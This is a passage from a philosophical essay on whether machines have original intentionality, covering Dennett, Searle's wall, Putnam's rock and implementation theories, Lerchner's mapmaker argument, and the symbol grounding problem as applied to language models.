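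He supports this with a story about a robot. Someone wants to survive until the year 2401 in a hibernation capsule, so she builds a large robot to carry the capsule and protect it. She will be asleep for four centuries and cannot steer it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, form alliances with other robots and make its own plans, some of which may go against her interests. Dennett then reasons as follows:

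1. Those who hold that artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that the robot's states mean something only because of its owner's purposes, however capable it becomes.
2. Natural selection produced people in much the same way, as vehicles that carry genes into the next generation.
3. So the same principle implies that people have only derived intentionality.

Dennett accepts this conclusion. He also thinks that function leaves some meanings unsettled. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. The signal in its visual system could be described as meaning "fly", in which case it was mistaken, or only "small dark moving thing", in which case it was correct. Dennett says that if the frog's evolutionary history supports both descriptions equally well, there is no fact about which is right, and he says the same of people's thoughts.

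### Replies on behalf of human thought

Whether the argument about the robot also applies to people depends on what "derived" means. The robot's owner had her own purposes and gave the robot a job. Genes, as Dennett emphasises, have no purposes and do not interpret anything. People therefore cannot get meaning from genes in the way a word gets meaning from its speakers. Dennett admits that it looks odd for real intentionality to depend on something with only as-if intentionality. A defender of original intentionality can therefore agree that evolution helped produce human thoughts and still deny that their meaning comes from anyone else's use or interpretation.

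Part of the disagreement may come from a confusion of terms. Van Moer (2006) argues that many philosophers confuse original intentionality with intrinsic intentionality, and that this has led to misunderstandings in the debate between Dennett and Searle. If what Jones means by "horse" depends on his past encounters with horses, then his meaning is not intrinsic, because what is inside his head does not settle it. But it may still be original, because nobody else gave it to him. The Panama example supports the view that meaning depends on history and surroundings, but it does not show that meaning always depends on an interpreter.

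*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) separates four claims in Dennett's discussion: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. The article argues that Dennett establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, since it makes little sense to say that people have only derived intentionality if the two kinds do not differ.

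Defenders of original intentionality also have a positive argument. In *Intentionality and Perception*, Jafarov (2019) explains Searle's view that speech gets its power to represent things from speakers' mental states. *Mental Representation and Meaning* quotes Haugeland making a similar point, that the meanings of written and spoken symbols derive from the meanings of thoughts. If thoughts also got their meaning from interpretation, that interpretation would be another thought, which would need its own meaning. Unless the series goes on forever, something must have meaning that it did not get from an interpreter.

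This argument is persuasive against the view that all meaning is borrowed, but it does not identify what has meaning of its own or explain where that meaning comes from. Searle attributed it to the biology of the brain. Dretske attributed it to learning, and told Dennett in a letter that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have any when it was made. Fodor objected that Dretske's account needs a sharp line between the period when a sign is still acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be used wrongly, and questioned whether anything marks that line.

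Philosophers have not settled this question. In the Brains blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the writer recalls three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University telling him that attempts to explain meaning in natural terms had failed, partly because nobody could say why a sign means "fly" and not "fly or pellet". He thought the attempts had made important progress. Ramos-Díaz's article shows that Kripke's side of the dispute is still active in 2026.

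Both sides agree that the two-bitser's state means what it does because of the people who use it. They disagree about whether that is true of every artefact or only of simple ones with no history of their own. The argument from multiple readings cannot settle this, because examining a person's brain on its own also cannot settle whether that person means plus or quus.

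## Whether computation itself depends on an observer

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued that a physical object runs a program only if somebody interprets it that way. This would make computation observer-relative, meaning that it exists only in relation to someone's use or interpretation. A banknote, for example, is money only because people treat it as money, though it is paper whatever anyone thinks of it. Searle was giving up an assumption he had made in the Chinese room argument, where he took it for granted that the man follows a program. Disputes about what a machine's states mean usually make the same assumption about the machine.

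### The wall behind Searle's back

Turing described a computing machine as writing and erasing 0s and 1s on a tape. Searle points out that a home computer contains no tape and no 0s and 1s, only electrical states that engineers count as 0s and 1s. Many other things could serve the same purpose. Ned Block described logic gates made from cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn suggested a group of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine.

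Supporters of computational theories of the mind usually welcome the idea that a computer can be made of different materials, and point out that a carburettor can also be made of brass or steel. Searle thinks the comparison fails. A device is a carburettor because of what it physically does, so nobody can make one out of pigeons. But on the textbook definition, a thing is a computer if people can assign 0s and 1s to its states, and he argues that they can do this to anything.

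For example, he said the wall behind him as he lectured was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that runs in a brain.

Searle did not rest his case on the wall. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude it, for instance by requiring the right causal relations among the program's states. His main argument would remain:

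1. A physical state is a computational state only if it has a computational role, such as counting as a 0.
2. Physics gives no state such a role, so somebody has to assign it.
3. So whether something computes depends on an observer.
4. So nobody could discover that a brain computes in the way that people discovered that hearts pump blood.

He compares computers with chairs. People might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but nothing functions as a chair until somebody uses it or regards it as one. Similarly, he accepts that scientists might find events in his brain with the same pattern as a text editor. The pattern would really be there, but calling it a computation would add an interpretation.

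Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* reconstructs the reasoning differently, starting from the premise that if a computer can be made of many materials, then anything can be a computer. That version fails if a stricter definition excludes the wall. Searle's own claim that nothing computes without an observer needs a separate reply, because it doesn't depend on everything being a computer.

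A common reply is to divide the computation into simpler and simpler steps until no interpreter seems necessary. An engineer can say that a computer calculates six times eight by adding six to itself seven times, that it adds by converting the numbers to binary and following a simple rule, and that at the lowest level it only switches between 0 and 1. Searle objects that someone still has to treat the lowest states as 0s and 1s, and that without that person there is only an electronic circuit. His opponents can accept this description and ask what the circuit lacks, since it goes through the same steps whether or not anybody calls its voltages digits.

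### What "intrinsic" can mean

Searle sums up his claim by saying that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. "Intrinsic" has several meanings, and the claim is much more plausible on some than on others.

Searle does not seem to use "intrinsic" only for properties of basic physics, such as mass. He considers photosynthesis and the pumping of blood intrinsic, and neither appears in basic physics. But he encourages the narrower reading when he says that "syntax" does not name a physical feature like mass or gravity.

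"Intrinsic" might also mean that a property depends only on the thing itself, not on its relations to other things. Being a moon is not intrinsic in this sense, because a moon needs a planet, but moons orbited planets long before anyone observed them. To reach his conclusion, Searle has to show that computation is not intrinsic in another sense, namely that it depends on what someone thinks.

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, separate these last two senses. A computational state might depend on the system's surroundings without depending on anyone's interpretation. They contrast a heart, which moves blood whether or not people call it a pump, with a coin, whose "heads" side is heads only by convention. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, similarly holds that describing part of an animal's visual system as computing a function picks out the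 real causal organisation that lets the animal detect edges. She accepts that the description is simplified, since real neurons are noisy and do much else.

Searle was more cautious in The New York Review of Books, where he wrote that nobody had yet given a clear sense to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers, but that someone still might. Several philosophers have tried by stating what a physical object needs to run a program, using a rock as their main test case.

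### Putnam's rock

Searle never explained how to find WordStar in a wall, but the American philosopher Hilary Putnam had already published a method for simpler cases in the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). Putnam had helped found functionalism in the 1960s and was now arguing against it. He claimed that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states, such as Turing's wheel, and an open system is one that outside influences such as light and gravity can reach.

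Suppose the automaton has no inputs and simply alternates between two states, A and B, once a minute. From noon to seven minutes past, it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Putnam's method can find this run in a rock:

1. Assume that the rock is never in exactly the same complete physical state twice during the seven minutes. This is plausible because its molecules keep moving and the light and gravity that reach it keep changing.
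2. Divide the time into seven minutes. Let r1 be the whole range of physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, r2 the range for the second, and so on up to r7.
3. Define A as "r1 or r3 or r5 or r7", and B as "r2 or r4 or r6". Logicians call such an either-or definition a disjunction.
4. By these definitions, the rock is in A during the first minute, in B during the second, and so on to the end.
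5. The laws of physics take the rock from r1 to r2 and from r2 to r3, so each state leads to the next, as in a real computer.

The same seven ranges also fit other automata. The last column below groups them to match Turing's three-position wheel turning freely.

| Minute | State of the rock | Alternating automaton | Turing's wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | A | q1 |
| 2 | r2 | B | q2 |
| 3 | r3 | A | q3 |
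| 4 | r4 | B | q1 |
| 5 | r5 | A | q2 |
| 6 | r6 | B | q3 |
| 7 | r7 | A | q1 |

A longer run only needs more divisions. If this is enough for implementation, functionalists must either say that a rock has whatever mental states come from running an automaton, or admit that running one has nothing to do with having a mind.

A rock has no inputs or outputs, so Putnam made a weaker claim about automata that have them. He argued that anything with the right outward behaviour would implement such an automaton, whatever happened inside it. Functionalism would then be no different from behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just behaving in certain ways.

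### What the rock would have done

Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock did in those seven minutes. They leave out Block's condition that the system would also have followed the table if its input had been different.

Suppose a lamp has a button that switches it on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp is off at noon, and someone presses the button at the start of every minute after that. The lamp goes off, on, off, on, off, on, off, which is the pattern Putnam found in the rock. If A stands for "off" and B for "on", the rock's states match the lamp's whole run.

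Suppose nobody had pressed the button at 12:03. The lamp would have stayed off for the fourth minute. But the rock would still have entered r4, which counts as "on", so the match would have failed.

Someone might treat a tap on the rock as a press of the button. Without the tap at 12:03, the rock would have entered a different physical state, which Putnam's definitions do not mention. A labeller could add that state to A by hand. But someone might or might not tap at each of six moments, which gives 64 possible sequences. For each one, the labeller would have to work out whether the lamp should be on, which is what the lamp's switch does.

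The same test separates a chip that runs a language model from Searle's wall. If someone types a different question, the chip goes through different states and produces a different answer, but the wall's molecules do nothing that corresponds to the change.

David Chalmers made this reply in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), but he also showed that it isn't enough for automata without inputs. Suppose an object has a clock, which moves steadily from one state to the next, and a dial that someone can leave at 1 or 2. We can count odd clock states as A and even ones as B when the dial is at 1, and do the reverse when it is at 2. The object then alternates between A and B, and would also have done so had it started in the other state. The same method works for larger automata if the dial has more settings.

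Chalmers concluded that the trick works because A and B have no internal structure. A real computer's state consists of many substates, such as the bits in its memory, and the next value of one bit depends on the present values of others. He therefore requires each substate to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts to affect one another as the program specifies.

A two-bit counter, which goes through 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00, illustrates this. The right bit changes at every step, while the left bit changes only if the right bit is 1. Someone could mentally divide a rock into two halves and label the successive states of each half to fit one run of the counter. But if the right half had been in a state labelled 1 when the left half was in its first state, labelled 0, the left half would have had to move next to a state labelled 1 to follow the program. The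 wiring of an electronic counter ensures this, but nothing in the rock does. A program with 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and the system must respond correctly to every one of them. An object that met this requirement would be organised like a computer, whatever it looked like.

On this account, every object still implements some computation. Chalmers accepts that a rock, for example, implements the automaton with only one state. This does not threaten functionalism, because no functionalist thinks that having a mind consists in running that automaton.

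Chalmers's requirement also bears on Searle's claim that programs have no causal powers. People often explain what a computer does by naming its program, for example by saying that a keystroke had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi and not another editor, emacs. Searle compares this with explaining that a book opens with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*. He thinks such explanations refer to what a programmer or author intended, while the hardware does all the causing. But two computers of the same make can respond differently to the same keystroke because their memories are in different physical states, and "it is running vi" is a short description of that difference. The explanation can be causal even if the program exerts no force of its own, just as a key's shape can explain why it opens a lock although the metal does the pushing.

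### Labels that come after the answer

Jack Copeland raised a different objection in *What Is Computation?* (1996). He accepts that some labelling would match Searle's wall to a computer, but denies that every labelling should be taken seriously. Searle's labelling is made after the fact, because someone must first have a record of what a real computer did and then label the movements of the molecules to match it.

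Suppose someone wants a rock to multiply 17 by 23. She can label its last state "391", but only after working out the product some other way. A pocket calculator's keys are labeled before anyone uses it, so it can give her a product she doesn't already know.

Timing alone can't be decisive, though. An archaeologist may dig up ancient gears, label them for the first time, and correctly conclude that the device predicted eclipses. Somebody else might label a rock's future states in advance and, by extraordinary luck, match a whole run of WordStar. Copeland also requires a labelling to hold for inputs that nobody gave. The archaeologist's labels meet this second condition because they also fit turns of the handle that nobody made, but the lucky labels don't, because they would fit only the one run.

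### Piccinini's mechanisms

Chalmers and Copeland start from a mapping between physical and computational states and add restrictions to it. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini starts from the parts of a machine and their functions. According to Ma and Kanai, he rejects simple mapping accounts because they make it too easy for something to count as computing.

On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process digits according to a rule. A digit is a physical state that the mechanism's parts reliably distinguish from other states, such as a voltage in a certain range. It need not stand for a number or anything else. A calculator computes because its memory, adder and other parts work together to process such states. The rock has no part with the function of processing digits, so no labelling could make it a computer.

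The account also allows for mistakes, since a mechanism can fail to perform its function. An artefact gets its function from people's purposes, so whether a calculator is a computer still depends partly on people. Piccinini thinks an organ's function comes from what it contributes to the organism's life. If so, scientists could discover that a brain computes even if no one has ever used it as a computer, contrary to the last step of Searle's argument.

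Searle could reply that functions are observer-relative too, as he argued in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). He says it is a fact that the heart moves blood, but saying that it is *for* moving blood assumes that survival is valuable. Even so, the brain's computations would depend on an observer no more than the functions of hearts and kidneys do, and biologists study those functions without treating them as arbitrary.

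### What people can still choose

Under each of these replies, some machines still have more than one correct description. Both readings of the logic gate, as AND and as OR, pass all the tests because they hold for every possible input.

People can also choose how to group physical states, though this freedom is less obvious. The philosopher Oron Shagrir devised a gate with low, middle and high voltage ranges. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. A binary description has to merge the middle range with either the low or the high one.

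| Inputs | Output | Low and middle count as 0, high as 1 | Low counts as 0, middle and high as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 0 give 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0 and 1 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
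| high, high | high | 1 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 1 give 1 |

The gate computes AND if low and middle voltages are grouped together, and OR if middle and high voltages are. Regrouping the voltages differs from swapping the names 0 and 1 because it changes which voltages count as the same.

The rest of the machine may determine which operation the gate performs. If the output goes to an alarm that rings only at high voltage, the difference between low and middle voltage doesn't affect the alarm, and the gate works as an AND gate for it. If the output also goes to a second alarm that rings at both middle and high voltage, the gate works as an OR gate for that one. Both facts hold whether or not anyone has described them.

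Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, hold that even a mechanistic account needs an observer, because physical facts alone never determine which states to distinguish, where the system ends or how to interpret it. For example, someone must decide whether the alarm is part of the machine. Ma and Kanai accept that scientists make such choices, but point out that a heart can likewise be described as a pump or as a gland, and that this does not make it a creation of its observers.

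Ma and Kanai have the stronger argument. A choice of boundary determines which facts a description covers, but it doesn't make the description true. People can still choose names, groupings and boundaries, but they have far less freedom than in the case of the wall, because every grouping has to fit how the parts respond to all their inputs. The replies don't settle which infinite function a finite machine computes, or what its states are about.

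### Lerchner's mapmaker

The argument returned in 2026 in a form that gives the observer a larger part. Alexander Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, although his paper states that its conclusions are his own. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that running a program could never make a machine conscious. His reasoning has roughly these steps:

1. A physical system computes only under a mapping that pairs its physical states with abstract ones.
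2. At the scale of chips and brains, physical processes are continuous. They can settle into stable states, but they do not come sorted into a finite set of symbols.
3. The abstract states are concepts, and a concept exists only in a being that has formed it from its own experience.
4. So only a being with experiences can supply the mapping.
5. So computation always presupposes consciousness.
6. So computation cannot be what produces consciousness.

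Lerchner calls the being in the fourth step the mapmaker, because "observer" suggests someone who only watches. The mapmaker first forms concepts and then assigns physical tokens to them. Lerchner illustrates the second premise with a transistor. Physics explains why it holds steady at five volts, but treating a whole range of voltages as one symbol is a further act, which he calls alphabetisation. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event that doesn't change the computation.

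He illustrates the third premise with the colour red, arguing that an agent has to encounter many instances of redness before it can filter out their differences and keep what they share. He expects the objection that a program can sort data into clusters without having experienced anything. He answers that such a cluster is only a dense region in a mathematical space, and that it becomes a concept of redness only for a subject who has experienced red.

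The sixth step does not follow from the fifth alone. A child's parents were people before the child was, but the child still becomes a person. In the same way, conscious engineers might assign symbols to a machine whose activity then produced a new conscious being. To rule this out, Lerchner relies on the further claim that a computation is only a description of a physical process and so has no effects of its own. He says that expecting a computation to produce experience is like expecting the formula for gravity to exert weight.

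### The dispute over the second premise

Ma and Kanai accept part of Lerchner's case. They agree that a theory fails if it makes consciousness depend on which symbols people assign to a machine, because people can change the symbols without changing the machine. But they distinguish how people interpret a system from what the system implements. Calling a voltage "1" is a convention, whereas the circuit, once built, determines whether that voltage opens a gate and drives another transistor.

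This weakens Lerchner's point about 2.0 and 2.1 volts. Engineers can treat both voltages as one symbol because the next transistor responds to them in the same way. If it responded differently to each, the computer would malfunction whatever the engineers had decided.

Lerchner says that Piccinini's account hides the need for a mapmaker without removing it. His example is a device that steps through a fixed sequence of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the sequence can stand for a melody, the melody played backwards, a stream of share prices, or noise, and nothing in the voltages favours one interpretation over another.

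Ma and Kanai reply that this is true of a single sequence, but a computing mechanism also includes all the sequences it would have gone through under other conditions. A defender of Piccinini can add that a melody and a list of prices differ in what the voltages stand for, and that Piccinini never claimed that digits stand for anything.

Even a single sequence limits the possible readings. Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which appears in Lerchner's illustration, opens with one note played three times and then a lower one. Suppose a device plays this with voltages a, a, a, b. To read the same voltages as the opening played backwards, voltage a would have to stand for the lower note at the first step and the higher note at the next two. No fixed mapping from voltages to notes allows this. A mapping that changes from step to step does, but it would be an after-the-fact labelling like the one for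 Searle's wall.

Bishop and Nasuto side with Lerchner, though they think earlier writers anticipated his main claims. They cite Searle and Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in 1933 that the map is not the territory. In their view, a computational description can be extremely accurate and still be only a map. But that is true of any description, including a biologist's account of a nerve cell, and it does not follow that the thing described depends on the person describing it.

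Lerchner's account of organisms makes the second premise harder to defend. To avoid putting a little reader inside the brain, he says that the mapmaker is the whole living organism, whose metabolism filters the continuous environment into discrete states without the organism choosing how to divide it. If so, at least one kind of physical system does this without an outside interpreter. Lerchner then has to explain why a machine's circuits cannot, and his explanation is that organisms have experience. The claim that computation needs a mapmaker therefore cannot be an independent reason for denying that machines have experience.

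### Does the argument extend to understanding?

Lerchner's conclusion is about consciousness. It also applies to understanding if, as Searle thinks, nothing can understand without being capable of consciousness. For a reader who doesn't assume that understanding requires consciousness, the argument applies to understanding only through its third premise, that only a being with experiences has concepts, because a machine with no concepts could hardly understand a sentence.

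That premise is also the one his critics find least supported. The LessWrong essay *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* quotes Alex Bogdan's objection that Lerchner assumes having a concept requires consciousness, and so risks settling the question by definition. In his answer about clusters, Lerchner repeats the requirement without giving a reason that a doubter would have to accept.

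The premise is most plausible for redness, since many people would agree that someone who has never seen a colour lacks part of the concept. It is much less plausible for concepts such as prime number, mortgage or majority vote. A person shows that she understands "prime number" by explaining it, recognising examples and drawing conclusions from it, and she need not have had any particular sensation. A machine might therefore understand arithmetic even if Lerchner is right about red.

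The LessWrong essay also objects that processing symbols does have effects, since a signal in a robot can close its gripper. Lerchner's paper contains the answer that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and would have switched even if the symbol meant nothing, so the gripper is moved by the physical chip rather than by the meaning. Dretske raised the same difficulty about the soprano and the glass, and it applies equally to neurons. Lerchner replies that human experience is itself physical and can therefore be a cause. But then a machine's understanding might also be physical, and someone would have to show that it isn't.

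Lerchner says that his argument does not depend on biology, and that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution. He also grants that a robot with sensors and limbs can solve part of the symbol grounding problem, because its internal symbols refer to things in the world and not only to other symbols. In his view, though, the robot does not experience what the symbols mean. If understanding a word requires only the right connection between the word and the world, his argument gives no reason to deny that a robot could understand words.

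Searle's argument about syntax has a similar limit. A functionalist can agree to use "computation" only for processes that somebody interprets, and still say that a machine understands because of its causal organisation, whatever people call it. Ma and Kanai expect some readers to see their own view this way, as related to computational functionalism but not a version of it. Searle would still deny that such an organisation is enough for understanding, but he could no longer give observer-relativity as his reason.

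## Whether links to the world can give a machine's symbols meaning

Most people know what "hamburger" means partly because they have seen, made or eaten one. The man in the Chinese room has never connected the Chinese word with an actual hamburger. Some of Searle's critics therefore proposed putting the computer inside a robot with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, so that it could learn words as a child does, by seeing and handling things. They accepted that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but thought that a computer with a body might. Searle called this the robot reply.

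### A camera for the Chinese room

Searle answered that a camera would only supply more symbols. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a ticker tape in the corner of the room produces a stream of digits, and the rulebook tells him how to use them along with the Chinese characters. He does not know that the digits come from a video camera, and he learns no Chinese from them. Searle also pointed out that the robot reply implies that running a program is not enough for understanding, which is part of his own case.

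Jerry Fodor granted that point in 1980 but rejected Searle's conclusion about robots. He thought a computer could have beliefs about the world if its states had the right causal connections to it, and that a connection running through a man in the robot's head was the wrong kind. He objected that Searle had found one kind of connection that fails and inferred that every kind would. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were the right ones.

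By 1991 Fodor had changed his objection. He now argued that the man does not run the program at all, because in a genuine run each symbol must directly cause the next effect, with nobody in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received, since the man intends to follow the program's steps and does so. Searle seems right about that, but Fodor's earlier objection does not depend on the later one, and human eyesight supports the earlier one. Someone who read the optic nerve's electrical pulses off a tape would have no idea that they came from a hamburger, yet people still see hamburgers. The man's ignorance of what the digits are about is therefore poor evidence about what the whole robot can perceive.

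The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that even the man in Searle's Chinese room would learn Chinese if he left the room and began to act among Chinese people. Crane agrees with Searle that handling symbols is not enough to give them meaning, but concludes that they might begin to have meaning once the outside world affects the room.

### The Chinese-Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the difficulty its usual name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Suppose a learner who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, and because the dictionary is finite, every search eventually returns to words the learner has already looked up. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round. An English speaker might work out what some words mean, as codebreakers do, by guessing which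 ones correspond to words she already understands, but a learner with no first language has nothing to match them with.

Symbol grounding means connecting symbols to things in the world rather than only to other symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish Harnad's problem from Searle's. Harnad asks how symbols inside a machine could mean something, whether or not the machine understands them, and he thinks the problem has a solution.

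Harnad's solution combines a neural network with a system of symbols. The network learns by trial and error to sort what its sensors detect into categories, such as horses and striped things. The names of these categories become the basic symbols, and the machine can learn other words from descriptions that use them. In his example, a machine that can already pick out horses and stripes learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then recognise a zebra the first time its sensors detect one. A learner can therefore use a dictionary once it has connected a small stock of words with things.

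Harnad did not think grounding a robot's symbols would necessarily be enough for understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argued in 2012 that such a robot would still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

The remedy explains how a symbol could become connected to horses, but a connection alone does not give the symbol meaning. Hoofprints are also connected to horses, yet a hoofprint cannot be mistaken about anything. Several philosophical theories try to explain what turns a connection into meaning.

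### A cow in the fog

Suppose a farm has a camera system designed to open the paddock gate when a horse approaches. The system opens the gate whenever it enters a certain state, H. One foggy evening a cow walks up, the system enters H, and the gate opens. If H means "horse", this is an error. But if H means "horse" only because the farmer wanted a horse detector, its meaning comes from the farmer, as the meaning of the coin machine's state comes from its owners. A theory of original intentionality has to explain the error without relying on anyone's interpretation of H.

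The simplest theory is that a state means whatever reliably goes with it, a relation philosophers call causal covariation. Suppose that in a year 900 horses, 80 cows in clear weather and 20 cows in fog come to the gate. The system enters H for every horse and every cow in fog, or 920 times. There is a horse at the gate on 900 of those occasions, about 98 per cent, but there is either a horse or a cow in fog on all 920. If H means whatever goes with it most closely, it means "horse or cow in fog", so the system never made a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

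Fodor proposed a remedy in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Cows in fog set off H only because horses do. If horses stopped setting it off, cows would stop too, but the system could lose its reaction to cows and still respond to horses. On Fodor's account, this one-way dependence makes H mean "horse", which correctly counts the reaction to the cow as an error. A critic can reply that horses and cows in fog both set off H because they have a certain outline, so perhaps H means "horse-shaped outline" and the system was right about the cow.

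According to teleosemantics, what a state was selected to do determines its meaning. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, one of the theory's founders, gives the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn other beavers of danger so that they dive. Even if most slaps are false alarms, a slap means danger, because beavers have kept the habit thanks to the times when there was danger. A theory based on covariation has trouble with such frequent false alarms. Teleosemantics allows for error because anything with a function can fail to perform it, as a heart can fail to pump.

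On this view, H could mean "horse" even if no engineer had designed it to. Suppose the system began as a network with random settings, and training kept the changes that opened the gate for horses and undid those that opened it for cows. Training would then have selected H for its response to horses, so producing H in response to the cow in the fog would be an error. Somebody chose what to reward, but that need not make H's meaning depend on their interpretation. A breeder chooses which sheepdogs to breed from, yet what a sheepdog perceives does not depend on how the breeder interprets its brain.

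Teleosemantics faces at least two problems. In Dennett's frog example, a history of selection may not be enough to determine whether the frog's internal state means "fly" or "small dark moving thing". The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy would talk as Davidson did, but it would have no history, so according to teleosemantics its first words and thoughts would mean nothing. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, while others think it refutes the theory.

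The third approach, conceptual role semantics, holds that a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. H might mean "horse" because it leads to states that mean "eats hay" and "may kick". The theory works well for "unicorn" and for words such as "unless", which do not stand for anything a camera could detect. It has trouble explaining why H is an error when the animal at the gate is a cow, because H leads to the same further states as it would if the animal were a horse. A defender can include the system's connections with its surroundings in the role, but must then explain which connections determine meaning, as the covariation theory must.

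Mistakes in reasoning raise a further problem for conceptual role theories. If someone infers from "this is a whale" that the animal has gills, she seems to have a false belief about whales. But her word "whale" also has an unusual role, so perhaps it has an unusual meaning. A conceptual role theorist must therefore say which inferences fix a word's meaning and which merely reflect people's beliefs.

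### The octopus and the bear

The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller applied the grounding problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how one speaker will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers.

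Small talk causes the octopus no trouble. When the remaining islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it can send back congratulations of the kind it has heard before. Then she writes that a bear is chasing her, that she has only some sticks, and that she needs to know what to do. Bender and Koller say that the octopus could not help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

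1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, which speakers intend to communicate.
2. The training data of a language model contain only form.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one side of it.
4. So a model trained only on form does not learn meaning.

The octopus story is now a poor guide to how well language models perform. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, the bear question, it gave no useful advice, but today's models readily do. Unlike the octopus, which had heard only two people chatting, they have learned from a vast amount of text about bears, sticks and emergencies. But the argument does not depend on bad answers. Someone who accepts it can say that a modern model has a far bigger dictionary than Harnad's learner but still only goes from one meaningless symbol to another.

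Language models handle symbols somewhat differently from the way Harnad had in mind. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that a model represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers, and that training moves the vectors of words used in similar contexts closer together. The relations between vectors are therefore not arbitrary, unlike most relations between symbols in older AI programs. They think a version of Harnad's problem remains, however, because a vector may be close to other vectors without being about anything in the world.

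The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill deny Bender and Koller's first premise. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, and that the relations among a model's internal states may capture much of it. If so, one can tell whether a model has meanings only by studying how its internal states are related, not just from knowing that its training data were text.

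Conceptual role theory is persuasive for words whose meaning is mostly their role in reasoning. A model that correctly infers "A" from "A and B" has at least something in common with a person who understands "and". But "coconut" also applies to some things and not to others. If the model writes that coconuts grow underground, a conceptual role theorist can call the statement inconsistent if it conflicts with the model's other statements about coconuts. To call it false, the theorist also needs a connection between the word and actual coconuts.

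### Borrowing a name

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen supply such a connection by denying the second premise. They argue that training texts contain more than bare form. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who disagree with them, retell one of their examples. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so what Lucy said is false, but it is still about Peano. She referred to him even though her only belief about him was mistaken and she could not have picked him out of a crowd.

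Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. Lucy got the name from a community that uses it for Peano. A language model got the name from the same community, through texts people wrote, so the name also refers to Peano when the model produces it.

This account deals with error better than conceptual role does. If a model writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, the sentence is false for the same reason as Lucy's. The account's requirements are less clear. A parrot in a mathematician's household can pick up the word "Peano", but few people would say that it talks about Peano. Lucy, unlike the parrot, can connect the name with mathematicians, proofs and people she has met. A supporter of Bender and Koller will say that Lucy can borrow a few names because she has grounded many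 other words for herself, whereas a model trained on text has to borrow all its words.

A model whose words refer in this way might also have only derived intentionality, because the words would get their reference from the people who used them first. That alone does not count against machine understanding, since Lucy's "Peano" gets its reference from other people too. But because the reference comes from other people, establishing what a model's words refer to would not settle whether the model understands them.

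### Training as a source of function

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. Referential grounding connects a state with what it is about, and sensorimotor grounding connects it with perception and movement. Relational grounding consists of links between words, communicative grounding is what speakers establish between them in conversation, and epistemic grounding consists of links to stored knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding is central to the problem, and that some language models have it.

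Their argument draws on theories that combine causal connections with a history of selection. Training a model to predict text rewards it for matching the text, not the facts. For example, many texts repeat the myth that Albert Einstein failed mathematics at school. A model that continues such a text with the myth has done exactly what this training selects for, although the sentence is false.

Developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters who know about Einstein's schooling will give lower ratings to answers that repeat the myth. The facts then shape the model through the raters, and some of its internal states may acquire the function of tracking those facts. If so, repeating the myth is an error by the model's own standard, much as opening the gate for a cow was. Coelho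 Mollo and Millière think that models trained this way are especially likely to meet the conditions for grounding. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they also allow that some models can meet them in limited domains without this training.

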